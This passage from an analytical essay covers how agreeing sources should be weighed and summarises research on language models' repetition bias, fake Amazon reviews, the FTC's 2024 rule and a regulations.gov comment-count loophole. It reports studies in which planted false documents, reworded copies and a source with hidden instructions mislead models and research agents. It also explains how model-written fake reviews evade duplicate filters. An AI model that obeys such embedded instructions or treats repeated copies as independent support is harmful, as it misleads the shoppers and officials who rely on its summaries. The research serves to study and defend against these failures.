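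A campaign might be evidence of a defect. If sellers of faulty chargers were twice as likely to pay for praise, the 15.6% would rise to 27%. But nothing in the 200 reviews supports that assumption, and the seller of a sound charger from an unknown brand also has a reason to buy praise. The calculation therefore treats a campaign as equally likely whether or not the charger is faulty.

These numbers show a weakness in the summary that attributes the hot plug to one reviewer. It ends with "No other review mentions overheating", which is true, but a reader who sees 200 reviews on the page will think that 199 other buyers didn't mention it. "None of about 80 other buyers mentions overheating" would describe the evidence much better.

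### Do followers add weight?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks what a novice should do when two experts disagree and one has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Adding a thousand followers to the guru's side should not move the novice at all, and neither should hearing one rumour from four people who each accepted it uncritically.

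The proof uses the likelihood ratio. Let $H$ be the claim, $X$ the guru's belief in it and $Y$ a follower's belief in it. The ratio for the two beliefs together is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

A blind follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1/1 and changes nothing. The same holds for a follower who agrees 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add weight, a second believer must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An eyewitness who saw the event separately would qualify, as would someone who heard the guru's reasons and tested them against objections.

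Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, for instance, a novice who knew how the two groups form their beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle is not true in general and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger group of experts. Followers choose whom to follow, and they may choose well. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's example of people who trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. They can't predict the weather themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters, and their trust is a reason to believe the forecast. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe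 Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the central claim, they would know which colleagues deserved that trust.

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013. Lackey distinguishes followers who merely parrot a source from those who exercise judgement by checking how reliable it is, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what they already know. A belief formed with such judgement adds support, Lackey argues, even if it rests completely on the source's word. A parroted belief adds nothing, but Lackey attributes that to the follower's irrationality, not to their dependence on the source.

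Barnett's chicken example is a good reply to that last step. The millions who judge by the bird's strut are rational and careful, yet their agreement counts as one opinion, so irrationality can't be the explanation. Barnett accepts that a follower who vets a source adds evidence, but says that the evidence comes from the vetting. If Chad checked Beth's record, decided to trust her and then missed the exam through illness, his favourable judgement would still support her answer, and copying her answer out would add no further support.

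The two sides may be closer than they appear. Suppose half of the reviewers who call themselves electricians really are electricians and judge a charger correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. If the odds start out even and one of these reviewers calls the charger dangerous, the claim is now 70% likely to be true. A former colleague then repeats the warning, and would have done so only for a real electrician. The colleague has never touched the charger, but the probability rises to 90%. Goldman's formula gives the same result, because a true warning is more likely than a false one to have come from a real electrician, so the colleague is more likely to repeat it. A second colleague who made the same check would leave the probability at 90%.

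Coady and Lackey are right that someone who took a belief from others can still add weight to it, and Goldman is right that the weight depends on whether that person checked it. A reader of reviews seldom knows whether the people repeating a warning checked anything, and repeating it takes only a few seconds. A summarizer should therefore give repetition little weight unless there is some sign that those people checked the claim.

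Coady goes further, arguing that belief in a rumour usually becomes better justified as the rumour spreads, because people drop implausible ones. Alexandra objects that a false story can seem plausible to a group that already holds other false beliefs. Research has found workplace rumours fairly accurate, but in a workplace the rumour matters to those who hear it, some of them know the facts, and everyone knows who tends to get things wrong. Strangers who share a frightening post about a charger they don't own lack at least the last two of these safeguards.

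### Four kinds of agreeing crowd

"Most contributors agree" can describe crowds with very different origins. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether it concerns a preference or a fact, and a public consultation usually collects views on both. Suppose the council that is planning a bypass receives 120 comments saying that residents oppose it and that it will double the traffic past a school:

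| Who sent the 120 comments | Residents opposed | Evidence that traffic will double |
|---|---|---|
| Separate witnesses, each with their own observations | 120 | Up to 120 reports |
| People who repeat a source, such as a newspaper article | 120 | About one report, plus a little for any who checked it |
| Real people whom a group organised to sign one letter | 120 | About one report, the letter's own |
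| Fake accounts | None, or one if the operator lives there | At most one report, from the operator |

Even the separate witnesses are likely to provide much less evidence about the traffic than 120 independent reports would. They may all have watched the same road in the same bad month, and none of them can observe a bypass that does not exist yet. They would be much better evidence on whether the present road is dangerous.

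The people who signed one letter are the easiest to misjudge, because their identically worded comments may arrive in the same week and look like the work of fake accounts. A system that deleted duplicates would reduce 120 residents to one, which would be wrong as a count of preferences. Each resident is the best authority on what they want, and a preference acquired from a leaflet is still a preference. The formula for the effective number of sources doesn't apply here, because it measures how well a crowd estimates some separate fact, and a tally only counts preferences. Even if errors in the letter's traffic forecast were perfectly correlated across the signers, all 120 would still oppose the bypass.

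The 120 signatures on the letter show that 120 people were willing to sign, but not that most residents agree, because the organisers chose whom to ask. Signing also takes little effort, so it reveals less about how strongly people feel than a personal letter would. Some signers may oppose the bypass only because they believe the traffic forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the council should tell them and ask again rather than assume they no longer object.

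The letter is about as reliable on traffic as the study or guesswork behind it. Lackey's point is that the signatures could add evidence if the signers had examined the forecast. Barnett's test is to ask how likely they would have been to sign if the forecast had been bad. It would be impressive if the organisers approached 130 traffic engineers and 120 signed, but if they emailed 12,000 supporters and 120 clicked a button, the signatures are almost no evidence about the road.

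Alexandra mentions a related debate about whether votes in elections are statements, preferences or resources. A consultation comment can be both a statement and a preference, and a summary can report the two separately, as in "120 residents oppose the bypass in a shared letter, which forecasts that traffic past the school will double." Readers can then see that all 120 people oppose the bypass and that the forecast comes from a single source.

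The same separation works for products. If 120 real customers in a seller's promotion say they like the charger's colour, they count as 120 people who like it, though the discount may have influenced them. If their shared text also calls the charger very safe, that claim counts once because it has one author. Fake accounts don't represent any customer's preferences or experience.

Some people who send a template letter also add a few lines of their own. One of the 120 might write that a lorry mounted the pavement outside the school on a particular date, and attach a photograph. She is a separate witness on that point. A summarizer that groups the letters by their shared text and reads only one copy would include the template's traffic forecast but miss her report.

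## How language models respond to repetition

When 120 reviews come from one text, a summarizer should give their factual claims about as much weight as claims from a single review. Language models often give them far more. *Repetition bias* is a model's tendency to favour a claim because its text appears more often, even when no new source supports it.

People have a similar bias, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the original 1977 experiment, in which college students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements that were repeated across sessions, whether or not those statements were true.

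Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* that language models reading conflicting texts tend to side with the majority. This is reasonable when the sources are independent, since the majority is then usually right, but it is a mistake when the model counts copies of the same source as separate sources.

### Separating a majority from repeated text

An experiment has to vary the number of sources separately from the number of times a text appears to distinguish a majority from mere repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert did this in *Whose Facts Win?*. They used profiles of 373 invented people, companies, buildings and other entities so that no model could already know the facts, and altered one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting profiles. In one pair, Sarah Kim, a small business owner, has a birth date of 15 October 1986 in one table and 14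 August 1987 in the other. The model reads both tables and has to choose a date. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

Their measure compares a model's answer with and without information about sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

Here $A$ is one of the two answers and $SP$ is the source preference. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% when neither table has a named source. If the probability rises to 60% when a government agency supplies the 1986 table and a social media account supplies the other, the model has a preference of 10 percentage points for the agency. The subtraction removes any bias the model has toward a particular date. Many models also favour an answer because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

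The models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second. Named individuals and social media accounts came last, with no clear order between them. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking wouldn't help the buyer with the hot plug, since all the reviewers are individuals. The models also ranked social media accounts with more followers above those with fewer, although followers can be bought cheaply.

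Schuster and colleagues then set the weakest kind of source against the strongest. A government agency gave one version of the fact, always in a single table, and social media gave the other version in one of three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Extra source? | Repeated text? | Average shift towards it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | Yes | Yes | 33.9 |
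| One table that names both accounts | Yes | No | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from one account | No | Yes | 30.0 |

The shift is the change from an otherwise equal test in which one account supplies one table. All 13 models switched to the social media table when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account, but they stayed with the government version when the social media table appeared once with two names at the top.

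The models shifted by 30 points when the same account appeared twice, but only slightly when the same table appeared under a second account's name. This is nearly the opposite of what they should do, because a second account adds evidence if it is independent, while a repeat of the same table adds none. The small effect of the second name may be sensible, since two accounts with exactly the same table have probably copied from somewhere, but nothing justifies the 30-point shift from repetition.

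In published figures, Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, preferred a government table to a table with no source by 29.6 points. Printing the unsourced table twice shifted the preference by 45.9 points, so the model then favoured the unsourced table by about 16 points.

Schuster and colleagues also tried telling the models to work out which sources support each answer and how credible they are, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved preferences back towards the government version. It did more against pure repetition than against two different accounts, so the models could make some use of the distinction. In most cases, though, it wasn't enough to restore the original ranking. (Retraining one small model worked much better.)

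### Reprints as confirmation

In the charger example, the copies appear under many different names. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales tested something closer to that in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (November 2026). They studied news, where one agency story can appear in dozens of newspapers. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, their software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher because the sample left out many of the originals.

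In the main experiment, four models acted as fact-checkers. Each model read one or more short reports from invented news outlets, all making the same claim, and answered "true" or "false". The most informative claims were 80 lies about people who don't exist, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". The models had no knowledge to draw on, and none accepted more than 1% of the lies without a report. Three reprints of one report contain no more evidence than the report itself, so a model that counts sources correctly should accept the same share of lies after reading either.

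| Share of 80 lies accepted | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten reprints | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reprints, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

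For Llama 3.2, two extra reprints changed 52 of the 80 answers from false to true and none from true to false. The effect on phi4 was about as large. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "true" for almost any claim after a single report, so repetition had little further effect.

More copies of a lie did not always make models more likely to accept it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten reprints than with three. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but it still accepted only 61% when those were excluded. We therefore can't assume that 120 copies would have a much larger effect than three, or even the same effect.

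The names on the reports also mattered. When all three reprints came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies, while phi4 accepted 62%. The Llama 3.2 result is odd because the model was also one of the 13 tested in *Whose Facts Win?*, where printing a table twice under one account's name was enough to change its preference. A model's repetition bias on one task therefore seems a poor predictor of its bias on another, which is a reason to be cautious about extending either result to summaries.

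Metales and colleagues gave two of the models, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another round in which they could answer "unsure". This round showed that identical copies swayed Gemini considerably, an effect the true-or-false format had mostly hidden. When Gemini had to answer true or false, it accepted 64% of lies after one report and 76% after three reprints, a difference that could be due to chance. When it could answer "unsure", it accepted 11% after one report and 59% after three reprints.

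Gemini's response to the one-source note also looks more reasonable when it can answer "unsure". In the true-or-false version, Gemini accepted none of the lies with a note that the three reprints shared a source, though it accepted 64% after a single report with no note. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that Gemini treats the note as a warning instead of counting sources. But when it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single report without it, which is close to what a correct count of sources would produce.

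Models resisted false claims more when their training had covered the answer. phi4 accepted 7% of lies about well-known facts without any report and 24% after three reprints. A summarizer rarely has this protection, because the claims it summarizes are usually too specific to have been in its training, such as the temperature of one particular charger's plug.

### Why rewording matters

Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the largest rise in acceptance when the reports used different words. It accepted 76% of the lies after three reprints and 100% after three differently worded reports. With the "unsure" option, the figures were 59% and 100%.

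Different wording is weak evidence that sources are independent, because separate witnesses usually choose different words and identical text is a sign of copying. But a campaign's organiser can now get 120 different versions from a language model at almost no cost.

Convincing fake reviews take little skill to produce. Participants in a study by Meng and colleagues could not tell model-written reviews from real ones. The model had been told to vary the length and structure of its reviews, write casually, include some grammatical slips and redundant spaces, and work in personal memories of using the product. The 120 near-identical reviews of the charger are clumsy by comparison. A better campaign would contain 120 different stories, and a model that had learned to discount identical text might well give them more weight than reviews from 120 real customers who all wrote "great charger, fast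 delivery".

Rewording also defeats the simplest kind of copy detection. The software that Metales and colleagues used on news articles looks for shared runs of five words. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints, but when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it matched none of the rewrites. A reworded campaign can therefore pass a duplicate filter and then have its greatest effect on a model that gives duplicates less weight.

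A note that the three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story reduced Gemini's acceptance from 100% to 36%. The experimenters could add that note because they knew where the reports came from, but a shop often lacks that information.

Real web pages produce a similar pattern. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 of the questions, four models gave an initial answer and then read either different documents that opposed it or paraphrases of a single opposing document. The different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and the paraphrases changed it in 70% to 77%. Treating the paraphrases as separate support is the error that Shao and colleagues call double counting.

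Naphade's result needs some qualification. When different documents changed an answer, it took about 1.4 of them on average, compared with about two paraphrases. Paraphrases had the larger effect only as more were added. The paraphrase test may simply have gone on longer, because the average question had only four or five documents on each side, while a model can produce unlimited paraphrases.

In another of Naphade's tests, the models started with one document on each side. They changed their answers less often, and extra paraphrases had much less influence. Different documents influenced the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, more than paraphrases did, but some of the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. A set of reviews that includes the hot plug report also has a dissenting view from the start, which may weaken the effect of repetition.

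Naphade asked the models to reason step by step about the evidence, but this hardly changed their answers. When asked which document had influenced it most, Llama-3.1-70B identified the right one on only 26% of questions. A shop therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation to find out whether copied reviews shaped a summary, at least with models of that generation.

### Where repetition did less

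Some experiments have found much weaker effects. Bouleimen and colleagues had four models play social media users scrolling through five short feeds, with one post appearing in every feed. The models then rated statements from 1 to 7 for truth. Three small open models rated the repeated statement higher than new ones, and the increase was larger for statements they otherwise rated as doubtful. GPT-5-nano did not, and was slightly sceptical of repeated content.

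The researchers also asked for ratings of importance, interest and sentiment, to check whether the effect was specific to truth. One of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its ratings on all three. It seems to have responded to familiarity in general, which could still matter for a summarizer, because a model is more likely to include a point it rates as more important.

Kawada and Kellis report another partial exception. In their experiments, several pieces of evidence in sequence moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. Models therefore discount repeated evidence to some extent, but the discount is too small if each copy still adds weight it shouldn't.

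The most striking exception comes from agents that search the web and write long, structured reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and added documents supporting it to the material the agents could find. Without those documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% did, averaged over six combinations of software and model. Adding more documents made little difference, as the average was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The number of documents mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, whose rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

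A single document was so effective partly because it looked like a research paper from a prestigious institution. When Zhu and colleagues varied the format, using three documents at a time, papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases and social media posts in 37.5%. Timing mattered even more. False documents succeeded in 40.5% of cases when they arrived at the start of the research and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A review summarizer is always in the second situation, because it writes immediately after reading and does no research of its own.

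A model may adopt a lone claim that looks well supported, even when everything else in its sources contradicts it. This would help a competitor who invents a thermometer reading as much as an honest buyer who reports a real one.

### From choosing an answer to writing a summary

In most of these experiments, a model must decide what is true, but a summarization model doesn't have to. It can report that most reviewers praise the charger and that one measured a dangerously hot plug. A model that wrongly favors the repeated claim when it must choose might still include both claims in a summary if it has room.

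Models may not mention both sides of a conflict without prompting. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory statements in a collection of news articles and asked 12 models about the disputed fact. For example, the statements might name different people as a band's original singer. GPT-5.2 gave only one answer in all 2,400 tests with short collections, and in 2,385 of 2,400 with collections of about 25,000 words. However, the question ended with "Answer with only the full name", which practically rules out mentioning a conflict. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence, models reported more contradictions but still left most unmentioned.

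The experiments on repetition also differ from the charger case in other ways. *Whose Facts Win?* compares two tables against one, not 120 against one, and neither side offers any evidence beyond its source. In the main tests by Metales and colleagues, nobody contradicts the copied claim. No experiment tests a majority that simply doesn't mention the disputed issue, as when the charger's 120 reviewers praise the product without mentioning heat. Their reviews could leave no room for the warning in a short summary, even if the model treated it as fully credible.

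Another limitation is the age of the models tested. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest model Metales and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record in the test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu. But results in that test also differed widely between models of similar age, and a company that summarizes millions of reviews has a reason to use a small, cheap model anyway.

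*The SMeL Test* (2025) is one of two studies that look at summaries. A model has to write a summary while ignoring an unreliable source, and a second model checks whether that source influenced the text. The test has no condition in which the unreliable claim comes from a majority.

In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seven sources on each factual question. Four were close paraphrases of a correct reference text, one was correct but very brief, one contained a plausible falsehood, and one combined a wrong answer with hidden instructions to the model. The summaries had the right answer only 25.1% of the time on one set of questions and 15.6% on another. The model usually didn't follow the paraphrased majority even though it was correct, presumably in large part because of the hidden instructions. Telling the model to include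 only what most sources supported raised the first figure slightly, to 27.5%, and nearly doubled the second, to 30.2%.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues added four coordinated sources that contradicted every claim. A system that scored sources by their agreement with the majority gave the coordinated group high scores. But the test measured these scores, not the content of a summary written afterwards. No published experiment appears to have given a summarizer one evidenced claim and a majority of copied sources that deny or ignore it.

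### The missing test

Such an experiment would need products with known faults. Recalled products are a good choice, because Bhat and Culotta found that some reviewers had described the hazard before the recall. The experimenters would take one genuine early warning for each recalled product. They would also choose similar products with no fault and write an equally detailed false warning for each. Without the fault-free products, a summarizer that repeated every warning would get a perfect score.

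They would then surround the same warning with different crowds. For the charger, the sets of reviews might look like this:

| Reviews alongside the hot plug report | How much the summary should reassure readers |
|---|---|
| 79 separate buyers who don't mention heat | Starting point |
| The 79, plus one review that says the plug stays cool | Slightly more |
| The 79, plus 120 copies of that one review | No more than with one copy |
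| The 79, plus 120 rewordings of that one review | No more than with one copy |
| The 79, plus 120 separate buyers who each say the plug stays cool | Much more |

The shorter sets would need padding so that input length doesn't affect the result. The padding could be remarks about delivery from buyers who haven't opened the box, since these carry no information about heat. Another version would replace "the plug stays cool" with general praise, to test whether a campaign can keep a warning out of the summary without contradicting it.

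A summarizer that sees only text cannot fairly be expected to distinguish 120 good rewordings from reviews by 120 separate buyers. The experimenters should therefore run each set twice, once with the text alone and once with the text plus the platform's records of accounts, purchases and posting times. If a summarizer still treats the rewordings as coming from separate buyers when the records show a common origin, it is failing to use evidence it was given.

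Several other conditions should vary:

- **The evidence.** The warning appears with its thermometer reading and photographs, and again as a bare claim. If the two versions get the same treatment, the summarizer is responding to the claim and not to the support for it.
- **The number of copies.** Sets with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 120 copies would show whether the drop that Metales and colleagues saw at ten reprints continues.
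- **The order.** *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first, so the warning should appear in different places.
- **The instructions.** "Summarize what customers think" asks for the common view, while "tell a shopper what they need to know before buying" invites a warning.

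The simplest measure is whether the summary mentions the hot plug. The experimenters should also record whether the summary attributes the report to one reviewer or states it as fact, and how it describes the majority. "Most reviewers say the plug stays cool" would be a serious error if one person wrote 120 of those reviews.

The most important measure is what readers believe. People would read only the summary and estimate the chance that the charger has a fault. Their estimates should move with the evidence, as the chance of a defect did in the earlier calculation. Let $B$ be the readers' average estimate. Two differences would then carry most of the result:

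$$B_{\text{one copy}} - B_{\text{120 copies}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_{\text{120 copies}} - B_{\text{120 separate buyers}}$$

The difference in the finished summary between one copy and 120 copies measures repetition bias and should be close to zero. The difference between 120 copies and 120 separate buyers should be clearly positive, because real buyers who checked the plug are a good reason to worry less. A summarizer that ignored the crowd entirely would show no difference in either comparison, so it would pass only the first test.

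The experiment would need only about 90 products in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mention rate from 70% to 50%. Ten summaries of each of nine products would be a poor substitute, because summaries of the same reviews are likely to share the same omissions.

The instructions could still hide the effect. A model told to report the common view may leave out the hot plug with or without copies, and would then show no repetition bias. To detect the bias, the experimenters need at least one set of instructions under which the warning usually appears when there is no campaign.

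## Organised campaigns in shops and government consultations

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but organisers already make support look larger than it is. *Astroturfing* means passing off an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous support from unconnected people. Sellers on Amazon buy positive reviews, and summaries built on common themes may amplify them. In US rulemaking, campaigns send agencies thousands of comments on proposed regulations, although the law gives an argument no extra weight when more people make it.

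### Bought praise on Amazon

Sellers who buy reviews usually recruit reviewers in private groups on Facebook, Telegram and similar services. According to Zhai and Ching, the reviewer buys the product, posts five stars, and gets a full refund and sometimes a fee. Because the purchase is real, Amazon's policy of summarizing only reviews from verified purchases doesn't exclude these reviews. The main buyers of reviews are sellers of goods that cost about $15 to $40. For a $20 charger, 120 such reviews would cost $2,400 in refunds.

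Zhai and Ching argue that theme extraction favours paid reviews. Paid reviewers who hardly know the product praise general merits such as quality and value, while genuine buyers write about their varied experiences. In their reconstruction, Amazon's system ignores reviews that lack the most common keywords, so generic praise has more influence than an unusual experience. A more accurate keyword extractor would make this worse, because it would find the shared themes more reliably.

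They define overrepresentation precisely. Let $W$ be the number of extracted keywords that a review mentions, and let $F$ be 1 for a fake review and 0 for an authentic one. Summaries overrepresent fake reviews if

$$E[W \mid F=1] > E[W \mid F=0],$$

meaning that the average fake review mentions more of the keywords than the average authentic one.

To test this, Zhai and Ching used two sets of products. The larger has 16,851 products, collected in September 2025 from the first seven pages of Amazon's results for 159 popular searches. It doesn't label individual reviews as fake or genuine, so they also used a set of 3,389 products in which earlier researchers had identified sellers who buy reviews and people who write them for money. A review counted as fake if it gave five stars, was for one of those sellers' products and came from one of those reviewers. On average, 18% of a product's reviews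 met all three conditions.

They then counted how many of Amazon's displayed keywords each review mentioned, either word for word or in a sentence with nearly the same meaning. They also used a program to compare pairs of reviews of the same product and score how similar their meanings were, with 1 as the closest match.

| | Fake reviews | All authentic reviews | Authentic five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
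| Amazon keywords per review | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Text similarity | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Length in words | 58 | 46 | 43 |

If the charger's reviews followed these averages, the 120 suspicious ones would contain 48 keyword mentions and the other 80 would contain about 17. The campaign would write 60% of the reviews but supply 74% of the mentions. This would amplify the campaign's influence, but most of that influence would still come from the number of its reviews.

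The comparison with authentic five-star reviews is fairer, because happy customers tend to write similar things whether or not anyone pays them. More than half of the difference in similarity disappears in that comparison. Fake reviews are also longer, so they have more chances to include a keyword. Per word, they contain only about 17% more keywords than authentic five-star reviews. A long fake review still influences the summary more than a short honest one, but the difference in length suggests that generic wording is only part of the explanation. An average of 0.40 keywords per review also means that at least 60% of the fake reviews contain none.

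### How good are the proxies?

For the larger set, Zhai and Ching needed another way to tell which products have many fake reviews. They expected few for products that Amazon itself sells, because earlier research found that Amazon rarely buys reviews, and many for products with a poor grade from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews.

Both comparisons came out as predicted. Products that Amazon sells have 0.33 keyword mentions per review overall, compared with 0.45 for other products. Products with poor RateBud grades have 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

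The RateBud gap is too large for fake reviews alone to explain. If fake reviews mention 1.9 times as many keywords as authentic ones, a product with only fake reviews should score 1.9 times as high as one with only authentic reviews. The poorly graded products score almost exactly 1.9 times as high as the rest, so fake reviews could account for the whole gap only if nearly all of the poorly graded products' reviews were fake and nearly all of the others' were authentic. Unless Amazon's matching separates fake from authentic reviews much more sharply than Zhai and Ching's does, the two groups of products must differ in some other way too.

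One possible explanation is the number of reviews. On a product with 20 reviews, three mentions of a keyword are 15%. Zhai and Ching plotted mentions against the number of reviews and still found more mentions for the suspicious products, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is RateBud's grading, which takes the text of reviews into account. If it marks products down for generic reviews, it will select products whose reviews share keywords, whoever wrote them. Products with grade C, which RateBud labels "Good", also make up 70% of the supposedly suspicious group, but including them doesn't explain the gap, which is larger when only grades D to F count as suspicious.

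The most persuasive check uses price. Sellers refund fake reviewers' purchases, so faking reviews costs more for expensive products, and differences caused by fake reviews should fade as prices rise. Among products above $100, summaries for Amazon's own products are no longer less positive than those for other products. More than a quarter of the products cost that much, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result. But cheap goods from unknown brands may differ from Amazon's cheap goods in many ways that matter less at higher prices.

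The effect on tone is modest. Zhai and Ching asked GPT-4.1 to rate, from 1 to 5, the quality a reader would infer from each summary. After adjusting for star ratings, product category and position in the search results, they found that summaries of poorly graded products scored about 0.11 higher than the others. Since half of the products have average ratings between 4.3 and 4.6, a difference that small could still affect which one a shopper chooses.

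The effect on sales looks much bigger. Zhai and Ching compared Amazon sales ranks, where 1 is the bestseller, before and after Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023. Relative to similar products on the same search pages, the ranks of poorly graded products improved by about 20%, which would move a product from 10,000th place to about 8,000th. The ranks of Amazon's own products worsened by about 10%. The groups' trends had not differed significantly in the months before the summaries.

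There are good reasons to doubt that summaries caused all of this. The products come from search results in September 2025, two years after the change. An obscure charger that sold badly after 2023 would probably have dropped out of those results, leaving mainly the successful obscure products in the sample, while well-known products can fall far in sales rank and still appear. The RateBud grades also date from the end of the period, so a product may have acquired its suspicious reviews while its rank was improving. And in Wayfair's live test, summaries raised the cart rate by only 0.3%. Cart rates and sales ranks are different measures, but slightly more positive summaries seem unlikely to account for a 20% change in rank.

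The text comparison is therefore the strongest part of the study, and the sales result is the weakest. Neither measures whether genuine warnings disappear from summaries, but with a limit of eight keywords per product, generic praise probably displaces other keywords.

The study also cites research from 2022 that found very few fake negative reviews on Amazon, because attacking one rival is expensive and mostly benefits all the others. The earlier calculation, which assumed that rivals forge heat reports, may therefore be too pessimistic about the hot-plug review if the charger is sold on Amazon. But that research predates the ability to generate convincing text for almost nothing, and the shift towards negative reviews on Trustpilot suggests that fake ones may be more common on sites where posting a review costs less.

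### The 2024 rule on fake reviews

In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a rule against fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. Businesses may not write, sell or knowingly buy reviews, including AI-generated ones, that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. They also may not pay for reviews on the condition that the reviews are positive or negative.

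The rule also covers reviews by company insiders who hide the connection, company-run review sites presented as independent, threats against critical reviewers, and fake followers on social media. A business may not imply that its site shows most or all reviews if it suppresses negative ones. The commission can seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

A seller who refunds 120 people for posting five-star reviews of a charger breaks the rule, whether or not those people used it. A rival who invents a report of the charger overheating also breaks it. The rule allows sellers to offer a discount for an honest review, whether positive or negative, and to send past buyers general requests for feedback.

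The rule targets people who make and buy fake reviews, and exempts companies that merely host them. If a seller's campaign shapes Amazon's summary, the seller has broken the rule, but the rule sets no standard for how the summary should weigh reviews. A summary that omits the hot plug because only one person mentioned it also isn't suppressing negative reviews as the rule defines it, since the review remains on the page.

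### Comments on federal regulations

When a US federal agency wants to change a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain its final decision. Marcum and Paine, who have both had to read and answer such comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the process, doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. Agencies must respond to distinct arguments, but according to Cultural Heritage Partners' *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), they need not give an argument more weight because several people raise it. Mass form letters therefore seldom matter if the regulation is later challenged in court.

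For factual points, this is close to evidence weighting. In 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal spending, proposed letting political appointees decide which research gets grants. *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Wolfgang Ketterle, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected that quantum science needed twenty years of groundwork before its uses became clear. This is a specific reason to doubt that officials can choose promising research by its fit with current priorities, and it is equally strong however many other physicists say the same.

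Yet the number of comments gets most of the attention. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* gave the total as 98,900 on 9 July. The official counter stood at 496,769 by the close on 13 July, as McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics, but the real figure was about 164,000. A week later, Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put "almost half a million responses" below its headline.

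### How one comment could count as 999,999

The counter was part of regulations.gov, the website where most agencies collect comments. Anyone who attached a file had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. A commenter who answered yes could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. The question had a legitimate use, since one attachment can contain a petition with thousands of signatures, but the site did not check the answer.

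In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe how they tested the loophole. They chose a proposal about wilderness on public land with 310 comments and submitted one more, with an attachment that supposedly represented 999,999 entities. The next day the site showed over a million comments. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), an account of the test, doesn't blame reporters for trusting the total, because the explanation of how the site counted comments was several clicks away in a list of frequently asked questions.

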